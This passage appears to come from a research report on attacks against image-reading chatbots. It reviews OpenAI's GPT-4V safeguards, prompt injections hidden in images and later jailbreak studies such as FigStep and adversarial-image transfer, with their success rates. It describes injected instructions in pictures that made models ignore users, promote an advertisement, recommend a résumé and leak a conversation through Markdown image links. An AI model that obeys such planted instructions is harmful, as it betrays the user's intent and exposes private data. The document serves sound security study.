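The second test used what OpenAI called image synonyms, pictures that stand in for words, such as a knife for "kill". OpenAI took prompts it had used to test GPT-4, on subjects such as self-harm and violent or erotic material, and replaced words in each with up to two pictures. It wanted to make sure users couldn't get around refusals by showing part of a question instead of typing it.

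Such prompts are hard to filter because the text and the pictures may each be harmless. The words "How do I … the …?" could be about peeling potatoes, and a picture of a knife could come from a cookery book. The harm appears only when the model puts them together, so OpenAI trained the model itself to refuse. It made the training data from an existing set of text-only requests for illicit advice:

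1. OpenAI asked GPT-4 to pick the two most harmful short phrases in each request.
2. It replaced each phrase with an image collected from the web.
3. People reviewed the results to check that each request kept its meaning, and removed poor examples.
4. OpenAI combined the examples with various system messages, the background instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation. This was meant to make the refusals hold up in different settings.

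OpenAI added these examples to post-training, the stage after pretraining in which a model learns what to refuse. Afterwards, the model refused requests for illicit advice 97.2% of the time. OpenAI also wanted refusals to be concise, and the share that met this standard rose from 44.4% to 72.2%.

OpenAI didn't publish the number of test prompts or explain whether it had made them in the same way as the training data. If both were made the same way, the 97.2% would show that the model had learned to handle this type of prompt, but would be weaker evidence of how it handled other combinations of text and images.

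The percentages suggest that the test was small. All three match whole numbers out of 36 (35, 16 and 26), and 36 is the smallest number of answers that could produce 97.2%. If the test had 36 answers, the model failed to refuse once, which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 14%.

The red teamers found a similar weakness that didn't require image synonyms. GPT-4V usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but it sometimes wrote songs or poems praising hate figures or groups when the user supplied a picture instead of a name. OpenAI added refusals for some of these cases and acknowledged that it had not covered them all.

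### Checking the words in an image

OpenAI added a further safeguard against the simplest typographic attack, in which a user uploads a picture of a forbidden question. OpenAI's example was an image containing a question about how to build a bomb. The system used optical character recognition (OCR) to extract the text from images, then scored that text with the kind of moderation classifier that OpenAI already applied to typed messages.

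This check gives the developer a second chance to catch a forbidden question if the model fails to refuse it. It can miss a request if the OCR tool misreads the words or the classifier misjudges them. It offers little help against image synonyms, which replace the most harmful words with pictures. Because it looks for harmful content, it can also miss an instruction planted in a picture if the instruction itself is innocuous.

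### The missing test of optimised images

OpenAI cited Qi and colleagues for the idea that attackers could place some of the "logical reasoning" of a jailbreak in an image, but their paper describes a different attack. Their optimised images, some of which started as a photograph of a panda, contained no written or drawn reasoning, and the harmful request remained in the text. The paper mentions text jailbreaks based on role play and similar tricks only as background.

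The two attacks call for different defences. An OCR tool looks for words in an image, and training on image synonyms teaches a model to recognise what a picture means in a harmful question. Neither was designed for an image whose effect comes from its exact pixel values, such as an optimised picture of a panda that contains no words and still looks like a panda.

The GPT-4V system card cites the June 2023 attack but reports no test of it, or of any other optimised images, on the model. The card uses the term "adversarial images" for images with text laid over them.

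OpenAI didn't explain the omission. It may have thought the risk was low because ordinary users couldn't compute gradients on GPT-4V. But OpenAI had the weights, so it could have run the white-box attack itself and found out how vulnerable the model was in the worst case. Outside researchers had to rely on transfer, as in the tests that Dong and colleagues (2023) reported in *How Robust Is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*

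### Pictures that gave the model orders

On 4 October, an X user called Patel Meet posted an example that DailyAI later reproduced. The user had uploaded a picture and asked GPT-4V to describe it. The picture contained a written instruction to stop describing the image and say hello, and the model answered "Hello".

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", collected this and other examples in a blog post on 14 October, *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023). In one, Riley Goodside uploaded what looked like a blank white square. It contained off-white text telling the model to say that it didn't know what the text said, and to mention a 10% discount at Sephora, a cosmetics chain. When Goodside asked what the image said, the model followed the hidden instructions. Someone who saw only the white square would not have known where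 the advertisement came from.

Daniel Feldman tried the same idea on a résumé. He hid a line in it instructing the model to ignore everything else on the page and recommend hiring the candidate, which it did. The Decoder's *To hack GPT-4's vision, all you need is an image* included Feldman's caveat that the attack didn't always work and depended on the exact position of the words. These individual demonstrations show that the attacks were possible, but not how often they worked.

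Text in an image could mislead GPT-4V even when it contained no instructions. In *Grounded Intuition of GPT-Vision*, Hwang (2023) examined the model's descriptions of scientific figures and found it particularly sensitive to factually incorrect text in the images.

### How an image could leak a conversation

Johann Rehberger, who ran a security testing team at the games company Electronic Arts, demonstrated a more serious attack. He typed private text into ChatGPT and then uploaded a cartoon of a robot with instructions in its speech bubbles. The model followed them and sent a summary of the conversation to a server he controlled.

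The leak depended on how ChatGPT displayed its answers. It used Markdown, a simple formatting language in which a web address can stand for a picture. When an answer contains such an address, the user's browser automatically contacts the server there to fetch the picture. Rehberger's instructions made the model write an address that pointed to Rehberger's server and contained a summary of the conversation. When the browser requested the picture, the summary appeared in the server's log.

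Willison was surprised that this worked, because OpenAI had known about the problem for months. Rehberger and another researcher, Roman Samoilenko, had independently found the leak in spring 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server*. At that time, the instructions arrived as text. Willison (2023) explained in *Markdown images can steal your chat data* that Samoilenko's web page secretly added instructions to whatever a visitor copied from it, and the visitor then pasted them into ChatGPT.

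In July, Rehberger's *Image to Prompt Injection with Google Bard*, published on Embrace The Red, had also shown that Google's chatbot Bard would follow instructions in images. So both parts of the October attack were public before OpenAI launched image input.

Other companies fixed similar leaks faster. Rehberger reported one in Microsoft's Bing Chat on 8 April, and Microsoft fixed it on 15 June (Embrace The Red, *Bing Chat*). Google received a report about one in Bard on 19 September and confirmed a fix after Rehberger asked about it a month later (Embrace The Red, *Hacking Google Bard*).

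OpenAI had received Rehberger's report in early April but did not introduce a first safeguard until December, when ChatGPT's website began checking whether an address was safe before loading a picture from it. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger welcomed the change but found that small amounts of data could still leak and that the iPhone app did not yet have the check. Willison (2023), in a post with the same title, called the solution "half-baked" because OpenAI could have blocked all pictures from outside servers instead.

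### Why these were prompt injections

In these examples, ChatGPT followed instructions from the picture when the user had asked for something else. Its safety training didn't forbid saying hello, mentioning a discount or recommending a job candidate, and it would probably have done any of these if the user had asked. Rehberger's attack could have exposed a real user's private conversation, but it also worked by making the model follow instructions that didn't come from the user.

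In the demonstrations, the person who made the picture also uploaded it. In a real attack these would be different people, such as a job applicant who hides a line in a résumé and a recruiter who asks ChatGPT to assess it. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes Willison's rule that an attack counts as prompt injection only if it combines trusted text, here the recruiter's question, with untrusted text, here the résumé. The term "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a program expects ordinary data. Willison (2024) was still complaining the following March that people confused prompt injection with jailbreaking.

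The safeguards in OpenAI's card weren't designed for prompt injection, a term the card never uses. The OCR check might detect an instruction to say hello, but a moderation classifier wouldn't flag it as harmful. The same is true of an advertisement, whether the letters are faint or large and black. The screenshot test and the image-synonym training both dealt with forbidden requests.

The Decoder took the October examples as evidence that text in images remained a risk despite OpenAI's tests, and suggested that the company had overlooked low-contrast text. The first point is right if the risk includes any unwanted instruction in an image. But the examples don't contradict the 100% refusal rate, because none of them involved a request for forbidden content. Low contrast made Goodside's attack harder for a person to spot, but Patel Meet's attack worked with plainly visible words.

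Willison argued that prompt injection works because language models are "gullible". They are useful because they follow instructions, but nobody had found a reliable way to make them follow only the good ones. That makes prompt injection harder to fix than a leak through Markdown, which a developer can close by changing how the website loads images. Even with that leak closed, an image could still make the model give a false answer.

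Later research supports part of this explanation. In experiments that Willison described, models judged where a piece of text came from partly by its style. Rewriting the attackers' text to look less like the format the model expected from a particular source cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 10%. Image attacks also continued to work on commercial products. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits described hidden instructions that appeared only when a system shrank an image, and showed that the attack worked on several Google products (*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, 2025).

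### Two jailbreaks from the same weeks

Some users got the new image features to do things they were supposed to refuse. The Decoder reported that Andrew Burkard got GPT-4V to make fun of OpenAI's executives by presenting a photograph of them as a painting. The model would normally have declined to comment on people in a photograph.

Before the launch, OpenAI had trained GPT-4V to refuse to identify people from their faces, describe traits such as race or age, or draw unsupported conclusions about them, such as guessing someone's personality type from a photograph. OpenAI measured a 100% refusal rate on requests for such conclusions. Burkard's example differs slightly, since a joke about someone need not be a conclusion about them, but it shows that a false description of the picture could weaken the model's caution about people.

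The other case involved Bing Chat, which also used GPT-4's image input and, as Windows Central's *GPT-4 Vision* noted, was free. Microsoft had designed it to refuse to solve CAPTCHAs, but on 24 October, Windows Latest's *Bing Chat AI captchas* (2023) reported that it would still solve one if a user presented the puzzle in a different context or inside another picture. The OECD's *Bing Chat Exploited to Distribute Malware and Bypass CAPTCHA Safeguards* (2023) classified this as an AI incident because users had manipulated the system to bypass a safeguard.

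In both cases, the user changed the apparent setting of a picture that the model would normally have treated with caution. OpenAI's two jailbreak tests instead covered users moving harmful words from the text into an image. Its GPT-4V system card also described tests of how well the model could solve CAPTCHAs, but no test of whether it would refuse to solve them.

### Press reaction

Early coverage focused mostly on ChatGPT's new abilities. NBC San Diego described the update as OpenAI's biggest since GPT-4 and explained the new voice and image features. *GPT-4 Opens Its Eyes*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that excited early users had flooded social media with their experiments.

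The Stack's *OpenAI faces novel jailbreak risks with GPT-4v image service* gave more attention to the system card. It discussed OpenAI's safeguards alongside the work of Qi and colleagues, and noted that these researchers had attacked MiniGPT-4. But it did not say that OpenAI had tested a different kind of attack, so readers could easily have thought the safeguards were a response to optimised images.

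After the October demonstrations, some articles exaggerated the danger. Windows Central raised the possibility of another WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware outbreak, and described Rehberger's picture as containing instructions for "code execution". The picture had made the model write a web address, which gives an attacker much less power than running a program on someone's computer. The article also advised users to delete old conversations that contained sensitive information. That would have done little here, because the attack took information from the conversation in which the user uploaded the picture.

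OpenAI checked the words in images for harmful content, but this check did not stop the model from treating those words as instructions. VentureBeat's *Why GPT-4 is vulnerable to multimodal prompt injection image attacks* was therefore right about the weakness that mattered for prompt injection, though it wrongly claimed that language models have no step for cleaning their input and so treat every image as safe.

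## Testing optimised images on closed products

The attacks of June 2023 needed the target's weights, which Google and OpenAI keep private. To attack Bard or ChatGPT with an optimised image, outside researchers had to compute the image on other models and hope it also worked on the closed product. The first images tested this way could make closed products misdescribe a picture, but almost never made them comply with a harmful request. From 2025 some groups reported much higher jailbreak rates, but studies used different questions and judges, so it is hard to tell how much the attacks had improved.

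### The surrogate method

The attacker computes the image on an open model, called a surrogate, and then submits it to the closed product. If the image fails on the closed product, the attacker doesn't learn which pixels to change.

The method relies on the surrogate and the closed model being alike. Networks trained on similar images tend to learn similar features, and many open vision-language models share an image encoder. Attackers often optimise one image against several surrogates at once, because an image that works on all of them is less likely to depend on a quirk of one model.

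The attacker can target only the surrogate's image encoder, changing the picture until the encoder's vectors no longer match what a person sees. Alternatively, the attacker can target the whole surrogate model, changing the picture until the model writes a chosen text.

### Wrong descriptions from Bard and GPT-4V

Dong and colleagues tried both options on Google's Bard in September 2023. They asked Bard to describe altered pictures and counted how often the description was wrong.

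According to *Attack Bard* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the repository for the study's code and results, Bard wrongly described 22% of the images optimised on encoders and 10% of those optimised on whole vision-language models. It made no such mistakes on the unaltered pictures. Altered images also produced wrong descriptions 26% of the time on Microsoft's Bing Chat and 86% of the time on ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. In October the team added GPT-4V, which had a rate of 45%.

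Refusals lower these rates, because a product that doesn't describe an image can't describe it wrongly, so the rates don't rank the products by how well they recognise images. The Decoder reported that Bing Chat rejected 30% of the altered images, while GPT-4V often gave at least a vague description. If Bing Chat answered the other 70%, about 37% of its answers were wrong. That is closer to GPT-4V's 45% than its overall rate is, as expected given that both products used GPT-4's image input.

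Bard had a safety filter that was supposed to reject violent or pornographic pictures. In a separate test, Dong and colleagues found that altered versions of such pictures got past the filter 36% of the time. The test used 100 pictures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 46%.

Neither result is a full jailbreak. One test only made Bard describe images wrongly, which produced nothing forbidden. The other defeated a filter, but the user received only a description of a picture they already had. Neither test checked whether an optimised image could make Bard give harmful help that it would otherwise refuse. The Decoder's article did not distinguish between the two results and presented the whole study as evidence that safety mechanisms are easy to bypass.

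Later attacks on image recognition reached much higher success rates. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 paper with a claim of over 90% success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 in its title. They group that attack with Dong and colleagues' work as a way to change what a model identifies in an image, and treat jailbreaks as a different problem.

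### An attack that needed only the image encoder

Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in pieces*, used an encoder attack to produce actual jailbreaks. They needed access only to CLIP, the public encoder inside LLaVA and many other open models, and never touched the language model's weights. Their method starts from a target picture and looks for a different picture that CLIP encodes in nearly the same way:

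$$\hat{x} = \underset{x}{\arg\min} \; \left\| g(x) - g(x_{\text{target}}) \right\|_2$$

Here $g$ is the encoder, $x_{\text{target}}$ is the target picture and $x$ is the picture the attacker changes. In a harmless demonstration, the target showed a man riding a bike. The optimised picture looked nothing like it, but LLaVA described a man on a bike and answered questions about him. This happened because LLaVA's language model receives only CLIP's output, which was similar for both pictures.

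For the jailbreaks, the team chose targets related to forbidden subjects and paired the computed images with vague questions that were harmless by themselves. They ran 6,400 queries across eight categories of forbidden content on two open models, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2. Three people judged the answers without seeing the inputs, and they agreed closely.

| What the image imitated | LLaVA | LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
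|---|---|---|
| CLIP's encoding of typed words | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| A picture of written words | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| A picture of objects | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| A picture of both | 87.0% | 63.3% |

CLIP encodes both text and pictures, but optimising images to match its encoding of typed words almost never worked. CLIP places pictures and texts in separate regions of its vector space, and Shayegani and colleagues suspected that the language model had not learned to interpret images pushed towards the text region. They also warned that LLaMA-Adapter V2 only seemed safer because it was worse at understanding pictures.

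The optimisation in this attack mainly disguises the target image. The computed image has almost the same encoding as its target, so the undisguised target should work about as well on the model itself. The jailbreak succeeds because the model does not refuse when a picture supplies the harmful half of a question. Such pictures are much like the image synonyms that OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse.

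The team argued that the attack would threaten closed products that contained a public encoder. That is true, but outsiders didn't know which products contained one, and an image optimised on CLIP would work on a product with a different encoder only if the attack transferred. Both models in the jailbreak tests used CLIP. The team's examples with Bard and Bing showed only that the chatbots followed instructions written visibly in a picture.

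### GPT-4V and 1,445 harmful questions

*Red Teaming GPT-4V* (Chen, Han and colleagues, April 2024) reported the test that was missing from OpenAI's system card. The researchers collected 1,445 harmful questions from earlier studies, covering 11 kinds of forbidden content, and tried 29 text jailbreaks and three image jailbreaks on 11 models.

Two of the image jailbreaks were the optimised images of Qi and colleagues and of Bailey and colleagues, recomputed on a seven-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4. Llama Guard, an open model from Meta, classified the answers as safe or unsafe. The table shows the percentage classified as unsafe.

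| Model | No attack | Image by Qi and colleagues' method | Image by Bailey and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (surrogate) | 9.68 | 34.08 | 36.74 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 17.93 | 15.75 | 17.11 |
| Fuyu | 8.66 | 6.75 | 6.27 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.39 | 2.45 | 2.86 |
| CogVLM | 6.95 | 9.68 | 8.38 |
| GPT-4V | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The images roughly quadrupled the rate of harmful answers on the model they were computed on. They had very little effect on other models, and slightly lowered the rate on Fuyu and LLaVA. The limit on changes to these images was 32 brightness levels. Versions with other limits did no better on GPT-4V, where the highest rate was 0.05%.

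GPT-4V gave no harmful answers to well over a thousand questions paired with these images, so their true success rate was probably below about 0.2%. But each image was optimised on a single small surrogate model, so the result is weak evidence about stronger attacks. Chen and colleagues thought the images failed mainly because the harmful question stayed in the text, where GPT-4V could recognise it. That can't be the whole explanation, because FigStep, a typographic attack that moves the question out of the text, produced a harmful answer to only about one question (0.07%).

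Text attacks did a little better on GPT-4 Turbo. Suffixes computed with GCG raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.68% to at most 2.39%, and the best hand-written jailbreak reached 5.06%. The percentages for the hand-written attacks all match whole numbers out of 435, so these attacks were probably tested on fewer than a third of the questions, and 5.06% would be 22 answers. Zou and colleagues reported a much higher rate for GPT-4, but they tested an earlier version of the model and allowed several suffixes per request.

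The choice of judge matters even more. Chen and colleagues also scored every answer with a simpler method, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of refusal phrases such as "I cannot". Irrelevant or nonsensical answers can therefore count as successes. With no attack at all, 99.93% of Fuyu's answers passed this test, but Llama Guard classified only 8.66% as harmful. One hand-written attack on GPT-4 scored 98.85% by the phrase list and zero by Llama Guard.

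### Forty open models and almost no transfer

Chen and colleagues tested images from one surrogate. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) searched much more thoroughly for images that transfer, using more than 40 open models. They built 18 of these themselves, with different encoders, language models and training data, so that they could change one part of a model at a time and see whether transfer depended on it.

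The researchers optimised each image on many pairs of harmful requests and compliant answers, so that it would also work for requests outside that set. They had Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, score how harmful and how useful the answers were, so that an insult or an empty "Sure" would earn little credit.

They first attacked 30 models one at a time. Within 500 gradient steps, every image jailbroke the model it was optimised on, whether or not the language model had received safety training. None of the images jailbroke any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model.

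The researchers then optimised each image against a group of eight models at once. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it, although attacks on several models had transferred better in earlier research on classifiers and text. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

To find any transfer, Schaeffer and colleagues had to use models that were almost copies of each other:

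- **Extra training data.** Four models started from identical parts, and three of them trained on additional data. An image computed on the first raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model.
- **Longer training.** An image computed on a model after one pass through its training data had less and less effect as training continued. After three passes the score was about 40%, and the model already scored about 30% without an attack.
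- **A separate first stage.** Some developers, like LLaVA's, first train the projection layer by itself. An image computed on a model without this stage had no effect on a model with it.

Images computed on eight near-copies of a target did transfer strongly to it, except when the target had gone through the separate first stage. Outsiders have no near-copies of GPT-4V or Gemini, but they may have near-copies of a product whose developer lightly retrained an open model, so Qi and colleagues' warning about such products still applies.

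The results with the separate first stage suggest that much depends on how a model passes visual features to its language model. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspected that images give the attacker too much freedom, because there are so many possible pictures. Qi and colleagues had given the same reason for why images are so effective against one model. Both explanations can be right. The optimiser can easily find a picture that exploits the peculiarities of the models it is run against, even eight of them, and nothing in the optimisation favours one that works more generally.

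The study conflicts with some earlier claims. *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (Niu, Ren and colleagues, February 2024) reported strong transfer to four open models, including LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Schaeffer and colleagues considered the differences between the two set-ups important. They also noted that Qi and colleagues had shown higher toxicity on other models, which is a weaker result than a transferred jailbreak.

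Schaeffer and colleagues tested no closed products. They failed to find transferable images with one family of methods, but stressed that they were not claiming that none exist. They suggested that an attacker might need to restrict what the image could look like.

### Claims of transfer in 2025 and 2026

Three later papers reported jailbreak rates on closed models that look very different from Chen and colleagues' zeros.

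| Study | Closed model | Comparison | Optimised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Defense-to-Attack* | Gemini | "Vanilla" attack: under 5% | 38% to 53% |
| Cui and colleagues | GPT-4.1-nano | No attack: 26% | 38.8% |
| Cui and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | No attack: 28% | 42% |
| Cui and colleagues | Claude-3-haiku | No attack: 6% | 16% |
| *Jailbreak Connectivity* | GPT-5.6 | FigStep: 17.3% | 41.9% |
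| *Jailbreak Connectivity* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | FigStep: 19.7% | 47.1% |

*Defense-to-Attack* (2025) reports the largest improvement over its own baseline. Its images, computed on open models, succeeded on Gemini for over 45%, 38% and 53% of the requests in three question sets. In a separate test with unfamiliar questions, the method did better with one attempt per request than a rival attack did with five. Five attempts can be a large advantage, since an attack with a 20% chance of working each time has a 67% chance of working at least once in five independent attempts.

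Cui and colleagues followed the direction Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested. They restricted the image so that it would still work after being moved, turned or resized, and rewarded answers with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. They computed a single image on one open model with seven billion parameters and used it for every request.

Their tests on open models are the strongest evidence that transfer is possible. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded on four other models 57.6% of the time on average. The attack also adds wording to the user's request. Without the image, that wording succeeded only 25.5% of the time, mostly because of one weakly defended LLaVA model. Removing the restrictions on the image cut the attack's average success rate to 29.9%, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues' guess that too much freedom in the image hurts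 transfer.

The evidence on closed models is weaker. Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests, partly to avoid being blocked by the companies, and their percentages suggest that they used only about 50 requests. If so, the gains were six more successes on GPT-4.1-nano, seven on Gemini and five on Claude. Any one of these gains could be due to chance, but because all three models showed one, the image attack probably had some effect. It is unclear how much of that effect came from the added wording, because they did not test the wording alone on the closed models. All three models were also the small, cheap versions in their families, and larger models were harder to jailbreak in the tests on open models.

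An image made with Qi and colleagues' original method did worse than no attack on all three closed models. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' result but doesn't strongly confirm it, because the attack had already failed before anyone tested it on a closed product. The image also made the surrogate model it was optimised on less compliant with harmful requests.

In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked much more capable models. Between September and October 2026 they tested GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with images optimised on a small open model. They used GPT-6 as the judge and averaged the results of five runs, which is stricter than counting a request as a success if any run worked.

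Zhang and colleagues' attack also used more information about its target than a pure transfer attack does. They trained two small classifiers on the target's responses to earlier jailbreak images, to predict from an image whether the target would answer and whether the answer would be harmful. In tests on open models, removing either classifier lowered the success rate on the targets by 15 to 31 percentage points. An attacker can collect such responses from a closed product, since this requires only sending inputs and reading outputs, but has to query the product many times before the attack.

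The images were probably also specific to individual requests, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues wanted one image that worked for every request. Zhang and colleagues attempted that harder task only on open models. One image worked for 34 of 40 new requests on the surrogate and, on average, 22 of 40 on a second model.

Some of the questions Zhang and colleagues used are debatable as tests of harm. On GPT-5.6 the attack succeeded for 59.8% of requests for financial advice and 56.1% of requests for legal opinions, but only 20.6% of those about illegal activity. Cui and colleagues had dropped financial, legal and health advice from one of their question sets because models may reasonably differ on whether such answers are harmful. Zhang and colleagues published no results for plain text requests on the closed models, so it isn't clear how many of these questions GPT-5.6 would have answered without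 the attack.

FigStep's success rates give a rough idea of how much the measurements differ between studies. Chen and colleagues measured 0.07% on GPT-4V in 2024, and Zhang and colleagues measured 17.3% on GPT-5.6 in 2026. OpenAI's safeguards might have become weaker against this old and well-known attack, but different questions and judges more likely explain most of the increase. The 41.9% for optimised images on GPT-5.6 therefore can't be compared directly with the zero on GPT-4V. The comparison within Zhang and colleagues' study is more reliable because it used the same questions and the same judge. Their images worked more than twice as often as FigStep on both closed models.

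## Harmful requests written or drawn in pictures

From November 2023, researchers had more success with pictures that anyone could make than with optimised images. These attacks put the harmful part of a request into a picture, as written words or as a scene, and leave the typed part harmless. They need no access to a model's weights, so an attacker can send the same picture to any model that accepts images. An attacker needs gradients to compute an optimised image, and in most tests the result jailbroke only the models used to compute it.

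OpenAI had tested screenshots of forbidden text and added a text scanner before it launched image input. Most open models had no such preparation.

### FigStep

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2025), first posted in November 2023, is the best-known example of hiding a harmful request in a picture. It rewords a forbidden question as the title of an unfinished list and puts that title in an image. The typed message only asks the model to complete the list. For instance, a question about how to bake bread would become an image of the heading "Steps to bake bread", and the typed message would not mention bread.

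Gong and colleagues had GPT-4 write 500 harmful questions on ten topics that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. They asked six open models each question five times and read the answers themselves. They counted an attack as successful if any of the five answers contained prohibited content.

| Model | Question typed as text | FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 57.4% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 45.4% | 88.2% |
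| MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-Chat, 7 billion | 23.8% | 82.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna, 7 billion | 50.6% | 68.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna, 13 billion | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| CogVLM | 8.2% | 87.0% |
| Average | 44.8% | 82.5% |

The average gain is partly due to CogVLM, which often answered typed questions by saying that the image contained no information. Its 8.2% therefore doesn't mean it refused the rest. Without CogVLM, the averages are 52.1% for typed questions and 81.6% for FigStep.

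MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-Chat gives clearer evidence because its language model had strong safety training. On seven of the ten topics, it answered 5.1% of the typed questions, but FigStep raised this to 76.9%. On the other three, it already answered 67.3% of the typed questions.

Allowing five attempts per question makes FigStep look somewhat stronger than it is. In a smaller test with 50 questions, a single attempt worked 82% of the time on LLaVA and up to 60% on MiniGPT-4 and CogVLM. Those rates are still far higher than most optimised images achieved. On MiniGPT-4, FigStep succeeded for 82% of questions about illegal activity and 86% of those about malware, compared with 30% and 10% for Qi and colleagues' method.

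### Which part of FigStep did the work

Gong and colleagues tested which parts of the attack mattered by changing them one at a time, using the 50 questions and three of the models.

| Input | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| All of FigStep's words, typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| FigStep's image without the typed message | 4% | 34% | 0% |
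| Original question in an image, with a typed request to answer it | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| FigStep | 92% | 90% | 82% |

The attack depended on both the picture and the unfinished list. Typing the same words made it much weaker on all three models. On LLaVA and CogVLM, a picture of the plain question worked even less often than the typed question.

Gong and colleagues' explanation is that the models had learned to understand pictures but not to refuse harmful requests in them, because their refusal training had used only text.

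The FigStep paper compared forbidden questions with harmless ones on the same topics. For each question, it plotted in two dimensions the vector that the model's last layer computes for the whole input. When the questions were typed into MiniGPT-4, the harmless and forbidden ones formed separate groups. With FigStep, the groups overlapped, which suggests that the model no longer distinguished them. However, a two-dimensional plot can hide differences between the full vectors, and the plot doesn't prove that the overlap caused the harmful answers.

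This explanation also doesn't easily account for the failure of the plain question in an image. If refusal training did not extend to pictures at all, that version should have worked too. Gong and colleagues suggest that a direct question is more likely to trigger the model's safeguards than a request to complete a list. That is plausible, but it means the safeguards had some effect on pictures. The models may also have misunderstood some of the images, and the success rate doesn't distinguish a muddled answer from a refusal.

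### Pictures related to the request

MM-SafetyBench, first posted in November 2023, tests whether a picture related to a harmful question makes a model more likely to answer it. According to *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of multimodal jailbreaks, it has 5,040 text-image pairs in 13 scenarios. Its makers produced the pictures automatically, using the image generator Stable Diffusion and typography. Later researchers count 1,680 questions, which works out to three pictures per question.

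The benchmark showed that related pictures could compromise the open models of the time. When Gong and colleagues compared these pictures with FigStep on MiniGPT-4, the pictures were less effective, with a success rate of 38% for both illegal activity and malware.

HADES, a method from *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (2024), moves the harmful content of a typed request into a picture, puts a reference to the picture in its place, and then makes the picture itself more harmful. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) report in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* that HADES raised the rate of harmful answers by 20 to 40 percentage points across models. They point out that the increase can't be attributed to the picture alone, because HADES also changed the wording of the request.

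JailBreakV-28K, from April 2024, is much larger. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) reports that it has 28,000 examples covering many attack strategies. *MMJ-Bench* (2024), a later comparison of attacks and defences, describes it as mainly testing whether jailbreaks written for text models also work on multimodal ones. JailBreakV-28K also found that the type of image affected the success rate.

These collections supply the questions and pictures, but researchers who use them often choose their own judge and number of attempts.

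### Changing the picture but not the request

FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and HADES each change several things about a request at once. Two studies from 2026 changed them separately.

In *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined 272 harmful requests with six ways of wording them and five kinds of related picture. They presented each combination both as typed text and as words in an image, which made 16,320 prompts. They sent every prompt once to each of 16 models and had GPT-5 score the answers for harm from 1 to 5, counting 4 or more as a successful attack.

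Typed requests succeeded 50.7% of the time and requests written in images 40.6%. Misreading explains little of the difference. When Wang and colleagues excluded cases where a model had misunderstood the request, the rates were 50.9% and 42.3%. So by 2026, requests written in images were less likely to succeed on average, but the effect varied a lot between models. Switching between typed text and an image changed the success rate by 50.5 points on one LLaVA model but by only 0.8 points on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

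Accompanying pictures did make harmful answers more likely if they were related to the request.

| Accompanying picture | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.8% |
| Nature photograph | 35.5% |
| Random noise | 35.5% |
| Blank | 37.0% |
| Dangerous scene | 43.2% |
| Professional role | 43.6% |
| Scene of the task | 44.9% |
| Identity credential | 45.2% |
| Authorisation document | 47.7% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that pictures of official documents make a request look legitimate. But the wording of the text mattered more than any picture, with a gap of over 40 points between the most and least effective of the six wordings.

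Chen, Dawoud and colleagues varied only the image accompanying each harmful typed request. They used 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, and had GPT-4o mini grade the answers with StrongREJECT's scoring rules. On GPT-4o, the typed request alone succeeded 1.3% of the time, and adding an unrelated harmless picture lowered the success rate to zero. The rate rose to 28.4% when they replaced that picture with an attack collage, which spreads the written request over several tiles among other pictures.

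They then tested which property of the collage made it work. Increasing the number of different surrounding pictures from one to nine had no detectable effect. On one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, replacing each request's related scenes with those generated for a different request lowered the success rate by 11.9 points. This was the only effect they could attribute to a single property, and the same change had no significant effect on the other four main models. It is still unclear whether related scenes make the model less cautious or harmful scenes on the wrong subject make it more cautious.

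Two versions of the collage that differed in padding and borders were 19 points apart on another model, Gemma 3. Nobody had regarded the borders as part of the attack. If such details can matter more than the subject of the pictures, comparing two published attacks does little to explain why one works better.

The 2026 results show that images are no longer a generally unprotected route for harmful requests. Gong and colleagues may still have been right about the models of 2023, since developers have had years to add safety training with images. FigStep's success rate now depends heavily on the target. With one attempt per request, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues measured a success rate of 0% on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 73% on GLM-4.1V-Thinking, an open model from 2025.

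### Weaknesses that change with language

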